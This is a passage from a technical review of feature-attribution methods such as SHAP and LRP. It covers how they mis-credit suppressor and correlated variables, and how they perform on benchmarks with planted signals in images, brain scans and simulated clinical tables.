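Under the conditional rule, x₂ adds nothing when it comes first, because knowing it doesn't change the expected output. When it comes second, it adds 0.63. SHAP averages over both orders, so x₂ scores 0.31 and x₁ scores 0.47. Under the marginal rule, x₂ scores 0.62 and x₁ scores 0.16, so the conditional rule halves the score of the suppressor, x₂, for this person.

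Wilming and colleagues derive the general formula. In rearranged form, the conditional score of the suppressor is

φ₂ = ½ w₂ × (x₂ − E[x₂ | x₁])

This is half the suppressor's weight times the difference between its actual value and the value expected from x₁. Two patients of the same age can therefore get different scores for age because their blood pressures differ. That makes sense as an explanation of the prediction, but it makes the score even harder to interpret as a fact about age.

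Other value functions can give the suppressor zero credit. Wilming and colleagues analyse one that divides R², a measure of how well a linear model fits the outcome, among the features according to their weights and their correlations with the outcome. The suppressor scores zero if the calculation uses the full model's weights throughout, but not if the researcher trains a new model for every subset of features.

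### Proofs for other methods, and a test with 64 pixels

The same paper examines a dozen or so popular methods using the same two features. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and partial dependence plots all give the suppressor a non-zero importance whenever the noise is correlated. So do counterfactual explanations, which are based on the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the prediction. Here that would mean changing the person's age as well as their blood pressure.

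The proofs also cover two procedures that researchers use to check attributions. Permutation importance shuffles a feature between patients and measures how much worse the predictions become. With c = 0.8 and s₁ = s₂ = 1, the formulas give the suppressor a third of the informative feature's importance. Pixel flipping, a type of deletion test, also assigns importance to the suppressor. An attribution that ranks the suppressor highly would therefore pass a deletion test, because removing the suppressor makes the predictions worse.

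*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* had already found the problem empirically in synthetic images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal that distinguished the two classes was in the upper left and lower left corners, so any importance assigned to the right half was an error. A distractor unrelated to the class was in the upper left and upper right corners, so it overlapped the signal in the upper left. Random correlated noise covered the whole image.

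The experiment used 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, with 800 images for training and 200 for validation. The models were linear, the best type for these data, and they classified almost every image correctly at the strongest signal. The main score was the AUROC, the probability that a random signal pixel gets a higher importance than a random pixel outside the signal. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect map gives 1.

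LIME and two versions of permutation importance levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.6. SHAP, run in a mode that accounts for correlations, and LRP, run with LRP-0 and with α = 2, β = 1, did moderately well. In maps averaged over many images, both SHAP and LRP assigned significant importance to the upper right corner, and LRP gave it more importance than the lower left corner, which contained only signal. The methods that came close to a perfect score all used the covariance of the training data.

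The plain correlation between each pixel and the class, a baseline that ignores the model, also beat SHAP and LRP. This is partly because the ground truth was defined by association with the class. Still, a table of correlations would have been a better guide to the signal's location than an explanation of an almost perfect classifier.

These tests are deliberately simple, with normally distributed noise, linear models and suppressors that have no association with the outcome. Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be completely unassociated with the outcome, and it is unclear what the correct score would be for one with a weak association. No one knows how common the problem is in clinical models. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors occur widely in real datasets, but the 2021 benchmark paper describes their practical effect as hard to estimate and likely to differ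 between fields. It recommends simulations with realistic data from the relevant field.

A plasmode test can provide such a simulation, depending on the formula that generates the outcome. If the simulated outcome depends only on the recorded blood pressure, age adds nothing once the blood pressure is known, so it can't act as a suppressor. To include a suppressor, a team can make the outcome depend on how far each patient's blood pressure lies above the average for their age. Age then helps the model predict the outcome, even though older and younger patients have about the same simulated risk.

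### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues turn the requirement that suppressors violate into a formal criterion, the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if a significant non-zero score for a feature always means that the feature is statistically associated with the outcome:

eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent

A method must not give a significant score to a feature unassociated with the outcome, but it may give zero to an associated one, for instance because the model ignores it. Haufe and colleagues call this property necessary but not sufficient. In the April 2026 revision of their paper, they argue that three common uses of attributions depend on it.

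Scores that credit variables unrelated to the outcome make a model harder to diagnose. A radiologist who sees a high score on tissue that has nothing to do with cancer may reject the model, even though the model uses that tissue only to correct for image noise. Developers also can't use the scores to find confounders if the scores don't separate features related to the outcome from features that aren't.

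In scientific discovery, researchers treat features with high attribution scores as candidates for further study. If a gene's activity only helps the model correct for differences in how laboratories processed the samples, experiments on that gene will reveal nothing about the disease.

These attributions are riskiest when doctors use them to choose interventions. Changing a suppressor in the patient does not affect the outcome, even though changing it in the model's input changes the prediction. A method that credited only variables associated with the outcome would still not be safe for this purpose, since lactate is associated with death but isn't a useful target for treatment.

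The property has a drawback for discovery because it considers each feature alone. Suppose a disease occurs in people who have exactly one of two gene variants, and half the population carries each variant independently of the other. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, although the two together determine it completely. A method with the property could not give either variant a significant score. Haufe and colleagues mention unknown genetic interactions as something researchers hope to find with attributions, so for that purpose the property would need to consider groups of features.

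### The score can be right about the model

A good reply to this criticism is that age belongs to the model ground truth, so a score of −10 for age is correct if scores should be true to the model. A method that gave age zero would hide part of the calculation.

The reply succeeds for questions about the model and fails for questions about patients:

| Question | Can the score help if the feature may be a suppressor? |
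|---|---|
| Which inputs could developers remove without affecting predictions? | Yes, since a suppressor is one they should keep |
| Is this prediction sensitive to a wrongly entered age? | Yes for a linear model; otherwise run the model again with another age |
| Does a hiring model's calculation involve the applicant's sex? | Yes |
| Why does it involve the applicant's sex? | No |
| Is age a risk factor for the disease? | No |
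| Would changing the feature help the patient? | No |
| Has the model learned something medically false? | No, since an accurate model may need the feature |

Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may include a protected attribute to remove its influence. Suppose an aptitude test scores women lower than equally capable men. A model given each applicant's sex can correct for this. A regulator who sees a high attribution score for sex and demands that sex be removed as an input would leave the model with only the biased test results. Likewise, in the example X₁ = Y − X₂, the model's output is independent of X₂ if it uses both features, but depends on X₂ if it uses X₁ alone.

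Clinical papers rarely limit themselves to the questions that SHAP and LRP can be used to answer. When they describe the top features as predictors of death, or compare them with known risk factors, they make a claim about patients.

### Remedies that use the training data

The weights alone are not enough to identify a suppressor, because the same negative weight for age might reflect a real protective effect if the features were independent. Any remedy therefore needs information about how the features vary together.

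The simplest one is the activation pattern, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014 for linear models. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

In the two-feature example, the covariance for x₂ is 0.78 × 0.8 − 0.62 × 1, which is zero apart from rounding, so the pattern gives the suppressor no credit. But it does credit features that the model never uses if they correlate with the model's output. With the duplicate blood-pressure readings, a model might use only the cuff, and the arterial line would get the same score. This happens because the pattern describes relationships in the data rather than the model's calculation.

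Kindermans and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks with PatternAttribution, a modification of LRP. It estimates from training data which part of each neuron's input varies with the neuron's output, and uses only that part in the backward pass. It gives the correct attributions in their linear example. In VGG-16, covering the image patches PatternAttribution ranked highest reduced the network's confidence faster than covering those LRP-0 ranked highest, but this deletion test can't show whether PatternAttribution avoids crediting suppressors. PatternAttribution also scored well in the 64-pixel benchmark, but its maps for single images looked much like its average map, so a version for patients might give everyone nearly the same explanation.

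Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, note that PatternAttribution has shown weaknesses with non-linear suppressors. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with the linear approximation that LIME or KernelSHAP fits around one case. It applies this approximation to the training data and gives most weight to cases similar to the one being explained. Each feature's score is its weighted covariance with the approximation's output, divided by the variance of that output plus a small constant for stability.

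One example uses three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The outcome depends on whether the signals s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so x₃ is a suppressor in a non-linear problem. At every point, the weights of the linear approximation satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. The covariance of x₃ with the approximation's output is this sum multiplied by the variance of d, so it is also zero. In a simulation with 2,500 cases, LIME, KernelSHAP and gradients gave x₃ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

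This calculation assumes that the features are as strongly correlated near the patient as in the whole dataset. Among cases that closely match the patient on every feature, the features show little correlation, so the scores move back towards the original weights. PatternLocal therefore needs a fairly wide neighbourhood to identify a suppressor, which makes its explanations less local.

Gjølbye and colleagues compared PatternLocal with other attribution methods and two edge filters on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of geometric shapes planted in noise, and on brain scans with artificial lesions. PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the non-linear tasks. On one task, with shapes that moved and rotated against correlated noise, it performed about as well as the edge filters or worse. The filters failed on example brain scans where the lesions had no sharp edges. For every method,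 the researchers chose the settings that best matched the ground truth in a validation set. A hospital could not tune the settings this way on real patients, because it has no ground truth for them. PatternLocal also requires representative training data near each case, which a hospital may be unable to share.

Another approach is to remove the correlations before training by whitening, which transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested 16 attribution methods with five whitening transforms, using small XAI-TRIS images and three types of model. Averaged over all methods and tasks, the three best transforms brought scores almost back to the level reached with uncorrelated backgrounds. But the gains varied across attribution methods and models, and Clark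 and colleagues conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection against suppressors.

In Clark and colleagues' theoretical two-feature model, only partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that the other features can't predict, reduced the suppressor's weight to zero. But in their image experiments, it was one of the two least effective transforms. They explain that the two-feature result does not carry over to larger numbers of features.

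Even in the two-feature case where partial regression succeeds, the predictions depend on the patient's age as much as before. The method replaces blood pressure with blood pressure adjusted for age, so the new model can ignore the age column because the other column already includes age. This is arguably a more useful way to present the result to a clinician, because "high for her age" is easier to understand than a negative score for age. But the method requires training a new model, so it can't explain one that a hospital already uses.

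A clinical team can look for suppressors by reporting each top-ranked feature's own association with the outcome next to its score. A feature with a high score and no detectable association may be a suppressor, may matter only in combination with other features, or may have an association too weak to detect in that cohort. In all three cases, the score alone doesn't justify calling the feature a risk factor.

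## How well do they recover signals planted in images?

SHAP and LRP have recovered planted image signals very well in some tests and poorly in others. In the CLEVR-XAI benchmark, which uses rendered scenes of simple objects, LRP put 87% of its score on the right object for one set of questions. In the XAI-TRIS benchmark of shapes in noise, an edge filter that doesn't use the model beat nearly every attribution method on some tasks. Much of the difference in results comes from how the signal relates to its background, how strongly it stands out, and which settings the researchers chose.

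### Shapes in noise

*XAI-TRIS* consists of 64-by-64-pixel greyscale images that contain tetrominoes, which are shapes made of four square blocks. Models have to tell two classes apart in four versions of the task. The signal weight is the strength of the shape relative to the background, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | What separates the classes | Signal weight on white noise | Signal weight on correlated noise |
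|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T at the top left or an L at the bottom right | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, but they rescale the background instead of adding to it | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Moving shapes | A T or an L, anywhere in the image and in any of four rotations | 0.575 | 0.375 |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image, with the same sign (both added or both subtracted) or opposite signs | 0.1 | 0.1 |

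The image backgrounds are white noise, correlated noise and photographs. In white noise, every pixel varies independently. Correlated noise is white noise blurred until neighbouring pixels have similar values. Combining the three backgrounds with four tasks gives twelve scenarios, each with 40,000 images. The models are logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. The analysis includes only models that classified at least 80% of the test images correctly.

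The sixteen attribution methods include LRP and four estimators of Shapley values (KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP, Gradient SHAP and a sampling method), mostly with default settings. Four controls do not use the model: two edge filters, random numbers, and the image used as its own importance map. The benchmark presents its explanation scores as box plots, so its findings mainly show which methods did better.

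Most methods scored lower on correlated noise than on white noise, and the drop was clearest in the share of importance that fell on the moving shapes. Weak models can't explain the drop, because logistic regression classified 90% of the images correctly on white noise and 100% on correlated noise, even though the signal was weaker there. Correlated noise produces a smooth background, which helps the model. A pixel just outside the shape has nearly the same background value as a pixel just inside, so the model can subtract one from the other to isolate the shape. The outside pixel is then a suppressor, and the attribution methods assign it importance.

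*XAI-TRIS* counts those credits as errors because it defines correctness by association with the class, but they may still describe the model correctly. The lower scores are therefore good evidence against reading a heat map as showing where the signal is, and weaker evidence that SHAP or LRP misdescribed the networks. In the XOR task, as in the earlier example of two gene variants, no single pixel is associated with the class. The benchmark still counts the shapes as correct because the task is built so that together they determine the class.

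The Laplace filter outperformed nearly all attribution methods in the moving-shapes and XOR tasks when the background was correlated noise. This filter subtracts four times a pixel's value from the sum of its four neighbours, so it responds to abrupt changes in brightness. The blurred background contains few such changes, while the shapes have fairly sharp borders, so the filter picks out those borders easily. It has no such advantage on white noise, where every pixel differs from its neighbours. A method can therefore score well on correlated noise just by highlighting sharp edges. Domeniconi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by putting their shapes on crowded drawings full of edges unrelated to the class.

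The quality of the explanations also depended heavily on the type of model. On the moving shapes with correlated noise, explanations for the fully connected and convolutional networks differed greatly in quality, even though the networks were 99.5% and 100% accurate, respectively. By contrast, DeepSHAP, Gradient SHAP and the sampling method performed very similarly in most cases. *XAI-TRIS* names no best method because performance varied so much between tasks and models. It also advises caution about the moving shapes, because the models could learn them only with a signal so strong that the shapes stand out more than most real objects would.

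### A watermark on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution scores depend on what a network has learned about a signal or only on how the signal looks. Their signal was a watermark, a translucent logo with text that brightened part of the image. They prepared three versions of the training data from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had the watermark. In the balanced version, half of each did. The third version had no watermarks.

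For each version, they trained 25 small convolutional networks, using five splits of the data and five random starting points, and tested every network on all three kinds of data. The AUROC here is the probability that a network gives a random dog photograph a higher "dog" score than a random cat photograph.

| Training data | Tested on confounded data | Tested on balanced data | Tested without watermarks |
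|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks did much worse when the watermark no longer indicated a dog (first row), which confirms that they relied on it. A useful attribution method should therefore score the watermark much higher in these networks than in the balanced ones.

Clark and colleagues applied Gradient SHAP with an all-black reference image, LRP-ε, LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = −1, and two other methods. (Their β = −1 is equivalent to β = 1 in the earlier formula, which already has a minus sign before β.) They took the absolute value of each pixel's score, then divided the average for the watermark's pixels by the average for all pixels in the image. A value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels were, on average, scored as twice as important as the image's pixels overall.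 The table shows the values for watermarked test images, averaged over cats and dogs.

| Networks trained on | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded data | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Balanced data | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Data without watermarks | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

All of these values lie between 1.0 and 1.2 for the same photographs without the watermark. The Laplace filter, whose output doesn't depend on the network's training, gave the watermark a value of 1.7.

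Whether the test image had a watermark explained 63% of the variation in these values for Gradient SHAP, 67% for LRP-ε and 54% for LRP-αβ. The lowest figure among the five methods was 45%. Whether the network was trained on the confounded or the balanced data explained only 2% or 3%. A faithful method should respond when a watermark the network relies on appears in the image, so the high percentages alone don't show a fault. The problem is that the training data made so little difference. That difference was in the right direction for every method, and statistically clear with so many images, but a person looking at a heat map could hardly notice it.

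Another test uses a watermark in a fixed position. In the confounded data, a missing watermark is as informative as a present one, because it suggests that the photograph shows a cat. In photographs without the watermark, the area where it would have been should therefore get a high score, but it got about the same score as the rest of the image.

### Could the networks really be reacting to the watermark?

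High attribution scores on the watermark may well be accurate even for networks trained without watermarks, because these networks never learned to ignore the logo. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced data and 0.85 on confounded data. If the logo only added noise, the two drops should be about equal. The larger drop on confounded data, where most of the watermarks are on dogs, suggests that the logo tended to push the output towards "cat", although the size of this drop varied considerably between networks.

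This defence is less convincing for the balanced networks. Their AUROC was 0.89 on all three kinds of test data, so the watermark hardly affected their ability to separate cats from dogs, yet it still got a score 1.7 times the average. Some of that score could also be faithful, because a network may process the watermark's pixels in order to cancel it. But then the user would see much the same heat map whether the network had learned to cancel the watermark or to depend on it.

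The order of the three groups' attribution scores is also hard to reconcile with reliance on the watermark. Networks trained without watermarks scored higher than the confounded networks under all three methods, yet they lost at most 5 points of AUROC when the watermark appeared, while the confounded networks lost 13 when it stopped being informative.

Clark and colleagues' analysis may have hidden some real differences. They took absolute values, which discarded the sign, so a logo that always counts in favour of "dog" looks the same as one that counts for "dog" in some photographs and "cat" in others. They also measured importance relative to the rest of the image, which removes any difference in the overall size of the scores. A more direct test would add the logo to each photograph, record how much the network's output changes, and compare that change with the logo's score. Their image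 pairs, which differ only in the watermark, would suit this test.

### The horse and the watermark

The best-known success of LRP also involves a watermark. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP on a model that recognised horses and found that it highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in pictures of horses than of cars, so the model could use it as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. The case became a standard example of using attribution to find out what a model has learned.

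With LRP settings chosen to match the 2019 paper, Clark and colleagues reproduced its observation in the confounded networks, where LRP highlighted the watermark. But LRP highlighted the watermark almost as strongly in the balanced networks, for which it was not a shortcut. The highlighted watermark in the horse pictures is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned to associate the watermark with horses.

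Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested the diagnosis by editing the pictures, and it was probably right. The model no longer recognised the horse when they removed the watermark, and it classified a car as a horse when they pasted the watermark onto the car's picture. These edits test the model's behaviour directly and would be convincing without a heat map. LRP was useful for suggesting which part of the picture to edit, but someone who applied it to one of the balanced networks without editing any pictures could have reported a shortcut that did not exist.

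More recently, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used a set of celebrity portraits that all have a watermark, whose transparency depends on whether the person is smiling. LRP highlights the watermark, and in one portrait also the mouth. To attribute the highlighted watermark to shortcut learning, one would need the same control as before, a comparison with another network trained on portraits in which the watermark's transparency was unrelated to smiling.

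### Reversing the colour scale

The standard watermark experiment encodes the darkest pixels as 0 and the brightest as 1. Clark and colleagues repeated it with the scale reversed. The pictures were the same, and newly trained networks relied on the watermark to the same degree, with the AUROC of the confounded networks falling from 0.92 to 0.78 on balanced data. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark less importance than the same area got without it, while LRP-αβ still gave it more.

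A single-pixel example shows why this can happen. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.9 and the network's output rises by 2 for each unit of brightness, a slope of 2. Gradient SHAP multiplies that slope by the pixel's difference in brightness from the reference image, while LRP-ε with a small ε approximately multiplies it by the brightness itself.

| Reference value | Score on the standard scale | Score on the reversed scale |
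|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × (0.9 − 0) = 1.8 | −2 × (0.1 − 0) = −0.2 |
| 0.5, an average pixel | 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8 | −2 × (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.8 |

Merely renumbering the colours cuts the pixel's importance to a ninth when the reference is zero, but doesn't change it when the reference is an average pixel. The problem in Gradient SHAP therefore comes from using zero as the reference, not from Shapley values in general. LRP has no reference to replace, so its users would have to rescale the inputs or choose another rule.

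A second experiment changed the brightness of whole images, using 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. Each picture had separate input values for hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these pictures had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar data but 0.64 on data in which brightness was unrelated to the class.

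Darkness and brightness were equally informative here, since one indicated animals and the other vehicles. Even so, Gradient SHAP and both versions of LRP gave lightness more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whether the networks were trained on confounded, balanced or unaltered pictures. The gap was somewhat wider for networks trained on confounded pictures, especially with LRP-αβ, so the scores depended partly on training.

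Clark and colleagues conclude that salience, or how strongly a feature stands out in the image, influences attributions far more than what the network has learned does. The evidence supports this for small convolutional networks, default settings and bright signals. They tested no other network designs, and they did not control the animals and vehicles in the images, which may sometimes have received scores as high as the watermark's or higher.

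### Questions about coloured objects

The most favourable results for LRP come from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, which Arras, Osman and Samek released in 2020 and published in a journal in 2022. Its images show three to ten solid objects of different shapes, sizes, colours and materials on a plain grey surface, and some objects partly hide others. A network receives an image and a question about it, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The network learned from about 700,000 questions on 70,000 images, and the evaluation uses 10,000 new images.

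Exactly one object matters for each of the 39,761 simple questions, so LRP's score of 0.87 on the colour questions is hard to explain as a response to salience. An edge filter doesn't take the question as input, so it would spread importance over every object in the scene. With six equally conspicuous objects, only about a sixth of the importance would fall on the right one. LRP must have used information about how the network combined the image with the question.

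The benchmark also includes 100,000 complex questions, for which several objects can matter. A program finds the answer in steps, and Arras and colleagues used these steps to define the ground truth. For a question about shiny objects the same size as a small brown sphere, the narrowest definition includes only the sphere. A wider one adds the other small objects, and a still wider one adds every object the program selected. The network may not follow the same steps, so none of these definitions is certain to match its calculation.

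Several choices favour high scores. The background contains no information and little structure, so it gives the network few suppressors. Arras and colleagues also tried different versions of each method and ten ways of combining the three colour channels, then reported the best result for each method and measure. They acknowledge that ordinary users have no ground truth to guide these choices. The 0.87 is therefore closer to what LRP can achieve with the right settings than to what a hospital should expect with its own.

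The score also measures whether LRP finds the right object, not whether it shows why the network gave a particular answer. Sixt and Landgraf's comparison of right and wrong answers suggests that an LRP map with α = 1 and β = 0 could locate the tiny cyan sphere and still look the same for the answers "metal" and "rubber".

### Artificial lesions in brain scans

*Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification* (Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) applies the planted-signal test to medical images. The study added three to five artificial lesions to each two-dimensional slice of brain scans from about 1,000 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. The lesions resemble white matter hyperintensities, bright spots associated with ageing and dementia. Each slice contains either only round, compact lesions or only irregular ones, and the network has to classify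 slices by lesion type.

Oliveira and colleagues used VGG-16, a network that researchers often adapt to medical images after training it on something else. They compared versions pretrained on ordinary photographs with versions pretrained on brain scans labelled by the person's sex, retraining different numbers of layers on the lesions. Almost all the networks were more than 90% accurate. They then tested Gradient SHAP, LRP and several other methods at default settings, with an all-black reference image where a method needed one. The controls were two edge filters and a network with random weights.

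They measured precision among the top k pixels, where k was the number of lesion pixels in the slice. The analysis used 2,371 slices that all the compared networks had classified correctly. In example heat maps, most methods found most of the lesions, especially after extensive retraining, but they generally missed some.

Precision varied widely between slices. Even highly accurate networks had some very good and some very poor explanations, so average performance would be little help to a radiologist reading a single patient's scan. When only a few layers were retrained, networks first trained on photographs had worse explanations under every method than those first trained on brain scans. Because more accurate networks tended to have better explanations, Oliveira and colleagues also compared networks of similar accuracy, and those first trained on brain scans still had better explanations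 under every method.

This benchmark is closer to clinical use than those with cats or tetrominoes, but it probably overstates how well the methods work. The lesions are bright, and Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε tend to give bright pixels high scores when black is coded as zero. Clark and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the brain-scan study, now warn that conspicuous artificial lesions can inflate results. They would prefer planted signals that blend into the image.

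Every slice has lesions, and the class also depends on their shape. Highlighting a lesion shows where the network could find relevant information, but not whether the lesion's outline counted as evidence for "round" or "irregular". Oliveira and colleagues would have preferred to compare healthy brains with brains that have lesions, but decided against it because the correct explanation for a healthy brain is hard to define.

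### Settings that change the result

Most of the unfavourable results for LRP come from software defaults. The watermark and brain-scan studies used Captum, a software library whose default is LRP-ε with a very small ε rather than one of the usual mixtures of rules.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Its measures include the pointing game and the share of each attribution that falls on the target region of an image.

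| Method | Share on the target | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 2 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mixed rules (zᴮ, then γ = 2, then ε = 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Raising ε from 0.5 to 2 improved one measure and worsened the other, while the mixture did better on both. Testing only one LRP rule may therefore understate what the method can do, but users still have to choose their settings in advance. Clark and colleagues left their settings untuned for this reason. They add that a method tuned to highlight lesions that experts have already marked can only confirm what the experts know, and might miss a real feature they overlooked.

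Medical images may also need their own settings. Clark and colleagues cite 2025 work by Siegel and others on brain scans, whose statistics differ from those of ordinary photographs in ways that affect attribution quality. A rule that performs well on photographs of animals therefore needs testing on scans before anyone relies on it for them.

### From pixels to heartbeats and patient tables

Researchers have also planted signals in time series, and Oliveira and colleagues cite two such studies by Ismail and others, from 2019 and 2020. The watermark results suggest a risk for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Each heartbeat produces one tall spike and several smaller waves. If the baseline of the recording is coded as zero, a method that multiplies slopes by input values will tend to favour the spike. A cardiologist might find that sensible, even if the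 network had based its prediction on a slight change in one of the smaller waves.

A good test would plant the signal in a low-amplitude part of the heartbeat, using one set of recordings in which the signal is related to the diagnosis and another in which it is not. If networks trained on the two sets produced the same attributions, those attributions would not show that a network had learned to use the signal.

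The image results apply only partly to TreeSHAP and the tree ensembles that clinical papers often use. In the watermark and brain-scan studies, Gradient SHAP compared every image with a black one, whereas interventional TreeSHAP uses real background patients. Decision trees also split on thresholds such as "lactate above 4", so reversing a feature's scale doesn't change the possible splits. TreeSHAP scores should therefore not reverse as they did in the watermark experiment, provided the trees make equivalent splits.

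Credit for suppressors, by contrast, comes from the model. Age will receive credit in a tree ensemble that uses it to interpret blood pressure, just as pixels next to a tetromino do in a network. Unusual values can also act like bright pixels. In an additive model, marginal SHAP gives a patient's lactate a larger score the further its effect is from the average patient's, so an extreme value can dominate an explanation even if lactate matters little for most patients. That score would correctly describe this patient's prediction, but it would not identify lactate as one of the main drivers of death in the hospital.

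## How well do they recover drivers in tabular and patient data?

SHAP can rank the drivers in a table almost perfectly when the features are independent, but often ranks them badly when the features are correlated. Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England reported both results in a June 2026 blog post, *Explainability in machine learning*. They simulated two tables, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. One had independent features, and the other had mostly weak correlations, with a median correlation of about 0.20, as in many credit datasets. In both tables the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so the true ranking was the order of the weights.

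They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network on each table, then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. They used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the top ten features with the true order. Over 500 repetitions with independent features, the rank correlation stayed close to 1. With correlated features, the medians for the four ranking methods typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values. In many runs, one of the three strongest drivers fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no effect moved up.

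In a ranking of ten features, a correlation of 0.8 means that a feature is typically about two places from its true rank. A correlation of 0.3 means that it is typically 3.4 places away, compared with 4.1 for a random order. The worst of these medians are therefore only slightly better than chance.

Cickovic and Serafino blame the methods' assumption that features are independent, but that assumption can't fully explain the linear regression's errors. If all features have the same spread, a linear model's marginal SHAP ranking is the ranking of its weights, whether or not the features are correlated. A drop in agreement would then have to come from badly estimated weights or from a version of SHAP that isn't marginal, and Cickovic and Serafino don't say which version they used. If the spreads differ, the SHAP ranking can differ from the weight ranking without any error.

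### Two copies of one measurement

A model can misplace the credit before SHAP is even applied. Suppose a simulated outcome equals a patient's arterial lactate plus noise. The record also holds her venous lactate, which correlates with the arterial value at 0.99 but does not appear in the formula. Both features are standardised. Ridge regression, a linear model that discourages large weights, minimises

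(1/n) Σ(y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

The squares of the true weights, 1 and 0, add up to 1. Weights of ½ and ½ give almost the same predictions, but their squares add up to only ½, so the penalty pushes the model towards splitting the weight. With λ = 0.1 and a large sample, the fitted weights are 0.52 for arterial lactate and 0.43 for venous lactate. The scores below are for a patient one standard deviation above average on both.

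| | Arterial lactate (the driver) | Venous lactate (the copy) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in the formula | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal SHAP, ridge model | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Conditional SHAP, ridge model | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Marginal SHAP, model with the true weights | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP, model with the true weights | 0.505 | 0.495 |

Marginal SHAP halves the driver's score in the ridge model, even though it describes that model exactly. LRP-0 would give the same two numbers. Conditional SHAP halves the driver's score even when the model is perfect.

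Ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, would find the weights 1 and 0 with enough data. But a correlation of 0.99 makes each weight about seven times as uncertain as with independent features. With 500 patients and noise as large as the signal, the 95% interval for the driver's weight would run from about 0.4 to 1.6.

Clinical tables often contain several versions of one measurement. The hospital-ward model studied in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) included features such as the minimum, maximum, average and slope of the vital signs. If six versions of lactate equally share a total effect of 1, each scores about 0.17. Creatinine, with one column and an effect of 0.3, would then outrank each of them, although lactate's total effect is more than three times as large.

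Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping features and reporting one score per group. This works in the ridge example, where the two lactate scores add up to 0.95 and the penalty accounts for the missing 0.05. Grouping does not always work. In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained one neural network on two informative features, then another with two redundant features (random mixtures of the informative ones) and two pure noise features added. The SHAP scores changed considerably, and adding up the parts did not restore the original scores. A group score also can't show which feature in the group drives the outcome.

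### Is the error in the model or in the attribution?

Barr and colleagues also found an apparent effect of correlation that came from the background data rather than the model or the driver. They trained one network on two independent features and another on the same two features with a correlation of 0.5, using the same formula for the outcome. SHAP scores were smaller for the second network because the correlation had made one class more common, which raised the average prediction that SHAP uses as its starting point. When they explained the second network with the independent data as background, the scores looked essentially like those of the first.

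Other simulations define a correct attribution differently, so they locate errors in different places. XAI-Bench, the 2021 test suite from *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, compares SHAP scores with the trained model's exact Shapley values. *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models* (Islam, Weber and colleagues) uses simulated flight delays to compare SHAP scores with those from a second explanation method. Two further studies planted known drivers in their data. *EXPLANA* (Fouquier, Stanislawski and colleagues, 2025) tested a program for choosing features in studies of gut bacteria, and *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel, 2025) tested a model called RuleSHAP.

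| Simulation | Data | Model and version of SHAP | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Benchmarks* | All features correlated at 0.5; ten trials | Neural network; standard SHAP | The network's conditional Shapley values | Correlation of 0.81 with the correct scores |
| Islam and colleagues | 42 features modelled on real flights; 36,000 test cases | XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program; TreeSHAP | Scores built from XGBoost's own importance weights | Ranking score of 0.85, against 0.84 for LIME |
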